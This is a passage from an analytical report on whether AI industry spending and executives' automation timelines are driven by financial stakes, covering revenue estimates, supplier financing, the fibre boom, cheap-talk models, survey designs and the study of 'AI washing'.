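The sum also shows why companies that raise money for chips talk about the near future. Somebody who is sure that AI will automate office work in 2035 has no reason to buy the chips for it in 2026, because those chips will be worthless by 2035. To justify buying them now, a company has to argue that customers will pay for a lot of computing by about 2028. On their October earnings call, Amazon's managers said it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the opportunity would not last that long. They also predicted that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. These predictions imply a timeline for adoption, which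 investors can start to check within about a year.

### Required revenue and actual revenue

In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, made a well-known estimate of the revenue that AI companies need. He started with Nvidia's sales of about $150 billion a year. He doubled that because chips are only about half the cost of a data centre, then doubled it again because the companies that use the chips want a 50% margin. The result was $600 billion, but he could find only about $100 billion of AI revenue at the time, even on generous assumptions.

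Cahn's estimate is the total revenue that one year's chips must bring in over their life, though people often mistake it for a yearly target. It does not specify when the revenue must arrive. Applying his 50% margin to $700 billion of equipment gives $1.4 trillion over its life. The break-even calculation above, with the same margin, gives $369 billion a year, or about $1.85 trillion over five years. The difference of about $450 billion is the extra revenue needed to cover the cost of waiting for the money.

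Later estimates use other methods. In September 2025 the consultancy Bain & Company assumed that the industry would spend $500 billion a year on data centres by 2030, and that cloud companies can sustain capital spending of about a quarter of their revenue. The industry would therefore need $2 trillion of yearly revenue, and Bain expected it to fall about $800 billion short. Two months later the bank JPMorgan estimated that a 10% return on the AI investment it expected through 2030 would take about $650 billion of extra revenue every year, indefinitely. Bain's figure is about three times as large, mainly because its rule covers all of a cloud company's costs, while JPMorgan counted only the revenue needed for the investors' return. Bain's spending assumption has already proved too low, as the four hyperscalers will pass it in 2026. Applying Bain's rule to their $730 billion of spending gives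 a required yearly revenue of $2.9 trillion.

Nobody publishes a clean total for AI revenue in 2026, but company accounts allow a rough estimate. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48% to $33.2 billion. Attributing all of that growth to AI, a generous assumption, gives about $26 billion a quarter, or $105 billion a year. Anthropic adds about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace, for a total of $173 billion. That total counts some money twice, because Anthropic buys computing from both Google and Microsoft, but it leaves out OpenAI, Amazon's cloud and whatever AI adds to Meta's advertising sales, so the true figure could well be higher.

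Even so, revenue is well below the $369 billion a year that the 2026 purchases alone need to bring in. If it doubles every year, it will pass that mark in a little over a year, about when much of the new equipment should be running. But the revenue required will also rise, because the equipment that companies buy in 2027 will need revenue of its own. An investor can reasonably conclude from these figures that the spending will pay off if growth continues at its current rate for two or three more years, but not if growth slows sharply before then.

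### Suppliers that invest in their customers

AI labs get some of the money they spend on computing from their suppliers. In November 2025 Nvidia said it could invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft and to take a gigawatt of capacity on Nvidia's systems. According to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*, Satya Nadella said that the companies would increasingly be each other's customers.

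Such a deal costs the supplier less than it seems to. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, the lab spends the $10 billion on chips, and the chips cost $2.5 billion to make. The chip maker gets its cash back, owns shares in the lab, and reports $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of profit. If the lab fails and the shares become worthless, the chip maker has lost the $2.5 billion it spent making the chips. In the meantime, its reported sales have grown, but they are a less reliable sign of demand for AI because its own money paid for some of them.

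Under a March 2026 deal with Broadcom, Anthropic can pay some of its lease bills by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans the lender can turn into shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports an interest rate of 9%, which rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. Broadcom could then also convert the notes at 85% of the market share price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost Anthropic an extra $1.7 billion a year, so late revenue would directly hurt Anthropic's shareholders.

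Broadcom also guarantees some of the loans behind Anthropic's equipment. In October a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom's products and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders sell the equipment, and Broadcom makes up the difference between the sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding debt. If the debt were $40 billion and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. The equipment might sell badly, because fewer companies can use the specialised Google chips Broadcom produces than Nvidia's chips. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, says these guarantees protect each lender but concentrate the risk in the wider financial system.

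Google could provide Anthropic with a further $20 billion of financing and Amazon a further $15 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Even Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, may get funding from its suppliers, as Portfolio reports that the chip makers Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD have said they may buy up to $5 billion of its shares.

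The loop also affects the order backlogs that companies report to investors. Alphabet reports a backlog of $567.7 billion in work that customers have signed for but Alphabet has not yet delivered. Anthropic's $121 billion would make up about a fifth of that, if Alphabet counts the whole amount. Another $16.8 billion comes from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake.

Supplier financing is an old practice and can make sense for both sides. A chip maker knows more than a bank about what its chips are worth, and a fast-growing lab may be a good investment. Broadcom, Google and Amazon may offer Anthropic $77 billion in financing. That is less than 9% of Anthropic's commitments, so it will have to find most of the money from its customers and other investors. Its customers brought in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and this circular financing would be much more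 worrying without that revenue.

### Spending as evidence for the forecasts

People often defend a chief executive's timeline by pointing out that the company is backing it with hundreds of billions of dollars. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) partly accept this argument in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They treat investment as an implicit forecast and contrast today's spending with the AI boom of the 1980s, whose most ambitious single project received about $500 million over a decade.

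The firms that invest the most are often the ones that make the boldest timeline claims, so their forecasts and spending reinforce each other without being independent evidence. Suppose a chief executive expects AI to automate office work by 2028, says so in an interview and then orders $50 billion of chips. An investor who becomes more confident after the interview, and again after the order, has counted one person's opinion twice. The order shows that the executive probably means it, which is evidence against strategic exaggeration, but it can't show that the belief is right or rule out motivated belief. If the order encourages other companies to buy chips, and the executive then cites their orders as proof of demand, the investor might count the same opinion a third time.

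Sarma and colleagues do not apply this point when they summarise which signals to rely on. They rate capital investment "high" for robustness, and say the ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is. A signal that partly repeats the forecasts of the companies behind it should score lower on independence.

Companies may also spend heavily without believing the forecasts, partly because of rivalry. In April 2026 劉 wrote in *拆解科技巨頭最新財報* that the large technology companies generally see investing too little as far more dangerous than investing too much. Suppose a hyperscaler would waste $100 billion if it built data centres and demand came late, and would lose $500 billion of business if it didn't build them and demand came early. It should build if it thinks the chance of early demand is above one in six. A company that thinks early demand is unlikely can therefore spend as much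 as one that is sure of it, and an outsider can't tell them apart by their spending.

Sarma and colleagues add that a few very rich companies hold much of the capital and have few other investments that look as attractive. This explanation has weakened during 2026, because the companies now fund data centres by borrowing and selling shares as well as with spare cash. The four hyperscalers' free cash flow over the past 12 months was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. They and Oracle, a smaller cloud company, issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year. Alphabet also sold $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter, and Meta launched a share sale of about $35 billion in October.

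A company that needs outside money also has more reason to sound confident. When it announced its share sale, Meta (2026) told investors that its AI spending was already bringing "tangible returns" and that it would help bring "personal superintelligence" to billions of people. Investors have treated such statements with some caution. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% on the first trading day after it reported its third-quarter spending, although its cloud revenue had doubled. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reported that the credit-rating agency Moody's warned in July that spending plans could threaten credit quality at six large technology companies.

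The largest spenders do not always make the boldest claims. Fitzgerald counted how often companies mentioned superintelligence when reporting their results, and found no mentions at Amazon or Alphabet, the two that spend the most. Both justified their spending plans with growth in their cloud businesses. One word is a crude measure, but the count suggests that the circularity applies more to Meta and the AI labs than to cloud companies with orders from many customers.

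A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. If investors believe that powerful AI is close, they pay for more chips, which allow labs to train larger models and run more experiments. Powerful AI may then arrive sooner. Anthropic used at least two-thirds of its computing in the first half of 2026 for research, training and its own staff, so extra money for computing goes largely into improving its models. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a planning target, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it missed the target.

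Spending most directly influences AI's capability. It can also make AI cheaper to adopt, but adoption may still lag. Capable AI could therefore arrive on schedule while customers adopt it two years late, in which case the equipment must earn $341 billion a year.

### The fibre boom of the 1990s

Something similar happened to telephone and internet companies in the late 1990s. Executives and analysts often said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in a 1998 report. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, later traced much of the story to WorldCom, a telephone company that owned one of the largest internet networks and benefited from the belief that demand was growing very fast.

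Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman collected what traffic data they could find and published their estimates in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998). Traffic had doubled every three or four months for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but by 1997 it was doubling only about once a year. People kept repeating the earlier rate after growth had slowed.

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year and almost 25,000-fold in four years, while traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold in four years. Most network operators kept their traffic figures private, so an operator whose traffic was only doubling each year could conclude that it was losing customers to faster-growing rivals and needed to build more.

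Telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable across the United States and under the oceans. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers billions of dollars to buy their products. By the early 2000s, analysts estimated that operators were using only a few per cent of the fibre in the ground. Prices for network capacity collapsed, the fibre company Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Demand did eventually arrive, but traffic was doubling only once a year, so it took a little over three and a half years to reach the level that the 100-day claim implied after one. Most of the companies that had borrowed to build the network could not wait that long.

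The AI boom resembles the fibre boom. Suppliers are lending to their customers, and companies are borrowing to build ahead of demand and fear falling behind their rivals. The main difference is that AI companies already have customers who use and pay for what they have built. Google's AI models process nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for outside developers and other users of its interfaces, more than four times as many as a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year before. For each dollar it spent on computing, it earned $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Fibre operators had far more capacity than they could sell, whereas Anthropic says its customers consistently want more computing than it has.

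These figures deserve some caution. Token counts rise when a model writes longer answers, even if the customer gets no more value from them. Some of the revenue comes from start-ups that are spending their investors' money, and it will disappear if the investors stop funding them. The telecoms companies also had real growth in 1996, but they wrongly assumed it would continue at the same speed. A company that assumes 2026's growth rate will hold until 2029 could make the same mistake.

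In one respect, AI investors are worse placed than the fibre companies' lenders were. Fibre lasts for decades, so new owners who had bought bankrupt companies' cables cheaply could make money when video streaming increased demand. An AI data centre's buildings and power connections would also keep much of their value, but most of the money goes on chips, and chips from 2026 would be of little use to customers who arrive in 2032.

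## How a financial stake can shape statements and beliefs, and how to test for it

Heavy spending on data centres suggests that executives believe most of what they say about demand, but it doesn't show how they came to believe it or whether they exaggerate in interviews.

### What a biased speaker can credibly say

Suppose a founder privately expects AI to automate most office work in 2036 and would like investors to expect it in 2034. Investors know she owns shares, so they add two years to any date she gives. She knows this, so she says 2032 instead of 2034, and they learn to add four. If she faces no penalty for giving a false date, this can continue until investors learn very little from her dates.

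Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a speaker with a known bias can still convey. Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, presents their model as a manager talking to shareholders. Only the manager knows the truth, a number m that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The shareholders choose a number y and want it to match m, while the manager wants it to match m + b, where b is the manager's bias. Everyone knows b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between y and the number it wanted.

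We can apply this to automation by letting 0 stand for 2046 and 1 for 2026, so that higher numbers mean earlier dates. A bias of 0.1 then equals two years. With that bias, the founder can credibly tell investors only whether m is below or above 0.3, meaning whether automation will come after or before 2040. Investors then choose the middle of the range she reports, which is 0.15 if she says "below 0.3" and 0.65 if she says "above 0.3".

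The dividing line has to be at 0.3 because a founder who knows that m is 0.3 must have no reason to prefer one message to the other. She wants investors to choose 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both 0.15 and 0.65. If the line were at 0.5, investors would choose 0.25 or 0.75. A founder who knew that m was 0.45 would want them to choose 0.55, which is closer to 0.75. She would therefore claim that m was in the upper range, and investors would soon stop believing her.

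With more ranges, the same reasoning fixes every dividing line. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the lines in order, then:

aᵢ₊₁ = 2aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁ + 4b

Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b. With a bias of 0.1, the two ranges are 0.3 and 0.7 wide. A third doesn't fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the next two would be 0.4 and 0.8 wide, which adds up to more than the whole scale. A founder with half the bias can use three ranges, divided at about 0.13 and 0.47. Once the bias reaches 0.25, or five years on this scale, a founder can convey nothing. When she can use more than one range, her messages are vaguest about early dates, the ones she most wants investors to believe.

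Investors in this model lose information, but the founder doesn't fool them on average. They choose 0.15 in 30% of cases and 0.65 in the other 70%, which averages 0.5, the same as the average true value. Even her crude message removes 63% of their uncertainty, measured by variance. The founder loses too, because she can't convince anyone of a very early date when it is true. Both sides would be better off if she could commit to honesty.

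*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Wolitzky, 2024), includes a case in which the speaker always wants the same response whatever the truth is, so listeners learn nothing from what she says. A founder who wants the highest possible share price today is close to that position. A founder who can't sell most of her shares for a year, as at Anthropic, has more reason to worry about what investors will later think of her forecast.

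So exaggeration can support a share price only if some investors don't discount it. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) adds investors who take the speaker literally. Suppose that half of them do, and that the founder who expects automation in 2036 wants the average investor to expect 2034. She says 2032. The credulous half believe her, the others work out that she expects 2036, and the average is 2034. If only a quarter are credulous, she has to say 2028 to get the same average. In this model, the founder exaggerates more when fewer investors are credulous.

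The model assumes a scale with no upper end, but a forecast can't name a date in the past. A founder who believes automation will arrive in 2030 and faces the same investors, a quarter of them credulous, would need to say 2022, which has already passed. She and others like her would all say "next year" instead, and even careful investors could no longer tell their real beliefs apart.

There is some evidence that investors allow too little for analysts' bias. Michaely and Womack found that investors only partly allowed for the bias of underwriters' analysts. *Forecasting in a Polarized World*, a 2026 paper, found that stock analysts whose politics differ from a chief executive's make more pessimistic and less accurate profit forecasts for the company. Investors reacted to these forecasts much as they did to others.

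*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* finds that speakers inflate their claims less when lying has worse consequences for them, such as a legal penalty or a bad conscience. Jiang reports from a 2003 study of analysts' recommendations that investors who aren't sure whether a speaker is biased can believe bad news more readily than good. If Nvidia's chief executive warned that orders for chips were slowing, his shareholders would have good reason to believe him.

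### Beliefs that bend towards what pays

Someone who exaggerates has a more accurate date in mind, but someone with a motivated belief does not. An engineer with $5 million of stock options might look closely at good test results and find reasons to dismiss bad ones. She would then forecast early automation to her family as readily as to a journalist.

One way to look for motivated belief is to see what people do with their own money. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) did this for the 2008 financial crisis in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*. Many people suspected that bankers had known house prices would crash and had kept selling bad mortgage investments anyway. Cheng and colleagues took the names of mid-level managers in that business from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference, and used public records to find which homes the managers had bought and sold. They compared these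 transactions with those of stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and lawyers who did not work on property.

If the mortgage managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least not bought more. Instead they bought second homes and moved to more expensive ones, and their housing investments did significantly worse than those of the analysts and lawyers. Managers at firms whose own shares fared badly in the crisis did particularly poorly. Ing-Haw Cheng said in *What the Bankers Knew*, published by his university's Tuck School of Business, that people should ask whether the bankers had been caught up in the hype themselves.

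Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the premise of the study "somewhat flimsy". People buy homes for reasons other than profit, and the managers were earning large bonuses at the time. Cheng and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing the managers with analysts at similar firms and concentrating on second homes. They could not see whether the managers had hedged their risk in other ways, such as by betting against housing shares. Still, the study is good evidence that most of the managers were not hiding a belief in a coming crash.

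It is weaker evidence that their pay caused their optimism. People who already believed in the housing market may have been more eager to work in mortgages, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a fully rational person might also have missed the bubble.

The equivalent test for AI would be whether staff sell their shares when they are free to. Anthropic's founders sold less than 2% of their holdings in the listing. That fits a sincere belief in the company's future, but selling a large part would have scared off buyers, and the lock-up temporarily bars them from selling the rest. Ordinary employees' sales after the lock-up ends will be more informative.

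A sale of AI stock can also be misread. When SoftBank sold a nearly $6 billion stake in Nvidia, it was putting far more than that into OpenAI. Yet in November 2025, Michigan Public's *Here's why concerns about an AI bubble are bigger than ever* listed the sale among the signs of nervousness about AI.

### Who joins, and how colleagues come to agree

The selection effect can produce a large gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts without changing anyone's mind. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 50 expect office work to be automated in 2030 and 50 expect it in 2040. Twenty of the first 50 take jobs at AI companies because they think the work is urgent and the shares will be valuable, and five of the other 50 also join. The 25 insiders expect automation in 2032 on average, and the 75 outsiders in 2036. The four-year gap would be the same if the companies gave employees no shares,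 as long as the same people joined.

Conformity can then widen the gap. A new employee who expects 2040 will hear 2030 from four colleagues out of five, many of whom know more than she does. She could reasonably move her estimate partway towards theirs. But if each of them has done the same, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

Money makes this worse because one person's doubts threaten everyone's shares. Cheng and colleagues cite work by the economist Roland Bénabou on how wishful thinking can spread through a firm until its members are collectively blind to bad news. An employee who knows her colleagues will press on regardless of what she finds has less to gain from facing an unpleasant truth, because she can't sell her shares or change the outcome.

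Things other than pay can also bias people's beliefs. The analysts in *Forecasting in a Polarized World* seem to have interpreted the same statements by chief executives differently according to their politics. An AI company could separate the effect of conformity from that of money by asking its contractors when they expect AI to automate work, since they work beside the permanent staff and hear the same things but own no shares. If the contractors give the same dates as the staff, shares are probably not the main reason for the early forecasts.

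### The case that money drives the forecasts

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, is one of the best-known critics of the industry's predictions. He told Michigan Public in November 2025 that AI would add real value within ten years but that "much of what we hear from the industry now is exaggeration". He expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.55% over a decade, and thinks companies will find it profitable to automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

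Automation raises productivity a lot only if machines do the work much more cheaply or much better than people. Acemoglu argues that the very large gains in some forecasts would need something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. If he is right, a company whose valuation depends on such gains needs investors to believe that AGI is near, so it may want to predict rapid progress.

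However, Acemoglu infers exaggeration from the distance between the industry's forecasts and his own, so his case depends on how good his own forecast is. By August 2026 he was also praising the models' progress in coding and mathematical proofs, and he thought that people who still regarded them as parrots were refusing to acknowledge what the models could do. He suggested then that people escalate their claims about AI, as they do in politics, to get attention (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same*). That motive would also apply to people who own no shares, on both sides of the argument.

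Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that hype about AGI differs from ordinary product hype, which fades when the product disappoints. This "deep hype" consists of promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which nobody can check and which can keep attracting investment for years. He argues that venture capital encourages founders to overpromise, and that changes in their timelines often reflect funding rounds and competition. Sam Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

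This explains well why vague promises survive, but Belsunces Gonçalves does not test it. He lists predictions without comparing their dates with those of funding rounds. That comparison would be hard to make anyway, because a lab that raises money every six months is never more than three months from a funding round, so any statement it makes will seem suspiciously well timed. Some of the best-known claims are also quite easy to check. Suleyman's 18-month prediction runs out in August 2027, and a founder who only wanted to avoid being proved wrong would not give a date so soon.

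Other critics argue that frightening predictions help sell AI. If the head of an AI lab warns that AI will wipe out half of entry-level office jobs, he is also telling employers and investors that his product can do the work. *Russell's Teapot*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking in 2026, argues that such predictions are meant to frighten workers and impress investors. It treats the link between Silicon Valley's timelines and its fundraising as common knowledge and does not test it. It also argues that building ever larger models, the labs' current method, has reached a dead end, which progress since then has contradicted. In *The Prophets of Silicon Valley*, published in The Market Monetarist, the economist Lars Christensen makes the milder point that Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia are "not disinterested parties".

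### How defenders reply

Defenders of the AI executives argue that warnings are an odd way to sell a product, because they invite regulation. They usually cite Amodei. In 2025 he argued in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, and he also called for limits on chip sales to China, which drew a public rebuke from Huang, according to Big Technology.

His support for export controls is poor evidence of sincerity, because the controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His opposition to the moratorium is better evidence, because Anthropic would have to obey any new laws. Critics reply that large labs can afford lawyers and small rivals can't, so regulation might help Anthropic anyway. But a public that expects to lose its jobs might demand much harsher measures than Anthropic would choose, such as heavy taxes or a ban on new data centres. Anxiety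 about AI and a backlash against data centres were issues in the 2026 midterm elections.

If fear were generally good for business, we would also expect the companies that profit most from AI to spread it, but many of their leaders have done the opposite. In 2023 Satya Nadella told Wired that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", and Huang compared AI to a microwave oven in an interview with The New Yorker. Both were talking about whether AI might endanger humanity, not about jobs. It is still possible that fear helps a lab that wants to sell replacements for workers but does little for a company that sells chips or cloud services.

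Another reply is that some AI leaders believed in fast progress long before it could make them rich. The three commonly cited cases are not equally strong.

- Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, as Belsunces Gonçalves notes. DeepMind already existed by then, so he had a stake. But Legg had put a very similar date on his blog at the end of 2009, before he and his colleagues founded the company, and wrote that he had held roughly that view for ten years. This is the best of the cases, because he wrote down a date and later changes in his wealth hardly moved it.
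- Dario Amodei became convinced while studying tumours at Stanford that biology was too complex for human researchers alone, and that AI could help. He joined the Chinese company Baidu to work on it in November 2014, more than six years before Anthropic existed. His account of what he thought comes from an interview in 2025, when he had a large stake, though his change of career is a matter of record. It shows an early belief that AI would be powerful, but not a belief that it would arrive by a particular date.
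- Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He was already a prominent technology investor, and the sentence is about how dangerous such a machine would be, not how soon anyone would build it.

These cases count against the idea that AI leaders invented their beliefs to raise money. They don't rule out that money later led those leaders to predict earlier dates or use stronger language. They also fit the selection effect well. We remember Legg's forecast partly because he went on to build a successful company. Someone who made the same forecast in 2009 and then left the field would not appear on anyone's list.

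The last reply concerns people who were ready to give up their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Under OpenAI's paperwork, his refusal put shares he had already earned at risk. He told the New York Times that they were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he was prepared to lose them. After journalists published the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares, so he did not have to give his up.

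Kokotajlo later led the group that wrote "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI overtakes its human researchers within a few years. His case shows that a person can forecast very fast progress without hoping to profit from OpenAI's share price. It is weaker evidence about his former colleagues, since those who signed may have differed from him in their beliefs as well as their priorities.

### What sceptics have to gain

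People who predict slow progress can also have a financial stake. The clearest case is a short seller, who profits when a share price falls. Michael Burry, the hedge-fund manager who profited from betting against the housing market in 2008, was betting against Nvidia in November 2025 while he publicly accused the AI industry of accounting tricks. He could well be right about the accounts, but his position gave him a financial reason to exaggerate the problem, just as shareholders have a reason to play it down.

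Rival vendors are harder to spot. INET's article cites Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever, two leading AI researchers, as industry insiders who have given up on making language models ever larger. Each has founded a start-up that needs investors to believe in a different approach. Newman reported in Fast Company that Acemoglu is working on specialised AI tools, including one for lawyers, that do not rely on the big companies' models. Acemoglu also had a book coming out in 2026 that argues for redirecting AI.

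Commentators profit mostly from attention, and confident scepticism attracts readers as reliably as confident enthusiasm does. Christensen published his essay on his own blog and listed his affiliation with PAICE, a firm he co-founded, at the bottom. He also told readers that he had used Anthropic's model to help write it.

Sceptics generally have much smaller stakes than the founders, so we should expect those stakes to distort their forecasts less. But sceptics without an obvious stake have also been wrong. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and MIT fellow, told Michigan Public in November 2025 that AI had more or less stopped improving. A year later, that looks badly mistaken.

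### Four tests

Each explanation for insiders' early dates makes different predictions about what we would see in four kinds of comparison.

| Comparison | Strategic exaggeration | Motivated belief | Selection effect | Better information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with and without a stake | Stakeholders give earlier dates | Stakeholders give earlier dates | Stakeholders give earlier dates, and did so before they had a stake | Stakeholders give earlier dates, until outsiders see the same evidence |
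| One person before and after the stake changes | Date moves quickly | Date moves slowly | No change | Date moves only if access to information changes |
| Settings where lying is costly and where it is free | Later date where lying is costly | Same date in both | Same date in both | Same date in both |
| Forecasts and outcomes | Public forecasts too early | Public and private forecasts too early | Depends on whether the early believers were right | More accurate than outsiders' forecasts |

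To compare people with and without a stake, we need people who are otherwise alike. *Forecasting in a Polarized World* compares two analysts who cover the same company at the same time but differ in politics, and also compares one analyst's forecasts across different companies. For AI, a researcher could ask two engineers on the same team, one with shares and one without, how soon AI will automate their work. She could also ask two investors, one with shares in OpenAI but not Anthropic and the other with the reverse, which company will automate office work first.

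Following one person over time removes fixed differences between people, such as temperament. But people often choose when their stake changes. An employee who has begun to doubt her company's forecasts may sell her shares, and a researcher who saw only the sale and her later, gloomier forecast might wrongly conclude that the shares had kept her optimistic. Changes the person didn't choose, such as the expiry of a lock-up, are more useful. The speaker's situation should also stay the same in other respects. Amodei softened his tone on jobs in 2026 as his shares became more valuable, which we wouldn't expect if a larger stake simply led to more exaggeration. But his company was also preparing to list, so legal and political concerns may have affected what he said.

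Comparing settings where exaggeration can be penalized with settings where it can't is the only test in the table that clearly separates strategic exaggeration from motivated belief. A founder who privately expects 2036 might say 2032 on a podcast but should hesitate to put it in a document that investors can sue over, whereas a founder who has convinced herself of 2032 has no reason to change it. Lawyers complicate the comparison by adding warnings to almost everything, including forecasts that the company sincerely believes. US law also gives some protection to managers' forecasts, so a penalty can be less likely than it seems. A lawyer's general warning that results may differ is therefore weak evidence of exaggeration, but a founder's change from "within 18 months" to "in the coming years" needs explaining.

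Comparing forecasts with outcomes means measuring the signed forecast error, which is how far a forecast missed and in which direction. If a founder says 2027 and the automation arrives in 2029, the forecast was two years too early. Accurate insiders probably do have better information, though a few correct forecasts can also come from luck. The comparison can be biased because the shortest forecasts come due first. By 2030 we will know whether forecasts of 2027 were too early. We won't yet know whether a forecast of 2045 was too early, and we will know it was too late only if the automation has already happened. A researcher who scores only the forecasts whose dates have passed will therefore find too many early errors, whoever made them.

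### An invented survey

Suppose a researcher asks three groups when AI will be able to do most office work. The average answer is 2038 among people outside the industry, 2031 among former employees of AI companies who no longer own shares, and 2029 among current employees, who do own shares.

The current employees' date is nine years earlier than the outsiders' and two years earlier than the former employees'. The former employees also chose to join the industry, and most of them have seen unreleased models and internal test results, so they differ from the current employees mainly in having no shares. The two-year gap is therefore a first estimate of the effect of the stake. The other seven years would come from the selection effect, better information, and any other differences between the industry and the rest of the world.

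The hypothetical lab from earlier is worth $1,378 billion if its profits start in three years and $1,052 billion if they start in five. Investors who accept the current employees' date instead of the former employees' would therefore pay $326 billion more for it.

The estimate of two years could be too high. Former employees haven't used the newest models, so if those models are surprisingly good, current employees will give earlier dates. People who have lost faith in rapid progress are also more likely to leave, so the leavers might have said 2031 even while they owned shares.

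Comparing current and former employees could equally underestimate the effect of a financial stake. Beliefs formed over years at an AI company don't disappear when someone sells their shares, so former employees may still be influenced by their old stake. Some now have a new stake because they run AI start-ups or advise investors. Current employees may also be more cautious than they would like because company lawyers have told them not to make predictions, which would make the gap between the two groups look smaller.

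The cause of the seven-year gap between the outsiders' and the former employees' dates is uncertain for similar reasons. Part of the gap could also come from the former employees' old stakes. Outsiders have their own reasons to hope for a late date, since many are accountants, lawyers or managers whose jobs could be automated.

A better survey would ask the same people several times. Suppose all the employees predicted 2030 two years ago, when they all owned shares. Those who stayed now predict 2029, and those who left now predict 2031. Since both groups started from the same date, the researcher can rule out that the leavers were already more doubtful then. She still can't be sure the shares made the difference, because the stayers have also seen two more years of internal results. If she could also survey people who stayed but had to give up their shares, perhaps because of a conflict-of-interest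 rule, she could separate the effect of the money from that of the information.

She would also need a large sample, because individual forecasts vary widely. If answers within each group typically differ from the group's average by eight years, and she surveys 50 people in each group, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of 1.6 years. Even if there were no true gap, about one survey in five would show a gap of two years or more. Reducing the standard error to one year would require about 130 current employees and 130 former employees without shares, and there may be few such former employees who are free to talk.

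## How companies that adopt AI talk about it to investors

Banks, retailers and manufacturers are easier to study than AI labs because thousands of listed companies have been telling their shareholders about AI for a decade. Transcripts record what the companies said, and their employees' online CVs show whether they then hired people to work on AI.

Companies that adopt AI usually describe their own projects, such as an insurer building AI to process insurance claims. Unlike Amodei and Suleyman, they rarely predict when AI will automate office work in general. Critics use the term "AI washing" for overstating a company's use of AI, or AI's role in a decision such as a job cut.

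### Measuring talk and walk

Boyuan Li, a finance researcher at the University of Florida, wrote the most detailed study of AI washing. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) gives the method and full results as of July 2025, and Li presented a revised version on a conference poster in January 2026. Both versions cover 721 US listed companies from 2016 to mid-2024. Li left out companies that never discussed AI with investors, as well as technology companies, because many of them sell AI.

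Li calls what managers say about AI "talk" and measures it from earnings calls, in which they present each quarter's results to investors. Only the prepared remarks count, because managers control those completely. For each year, a program finds the 100 terms that appear in the most similar contexts to "AI". The list changes over time, and terms for generative AI join it in 2023. ChatGPT then reads the passages that contain these terms and answers questions about them, such as whether the company is actively investing and whether the work requires staff with AI skills. Li keeps only passages about AI that the company is developing itself, and scores them:

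Talk = 100 × (sum of each term's similarity to "AI" × number of times managers use it) / total words

If a manager uses a term with a similarity of 0.85 three times in a 5,000-word presentation, the score is 0.051, almost exactly one standard deviation (the usual measure of how far scores spread around their average). The score was zero in at least 75% of the quarters in the sample.

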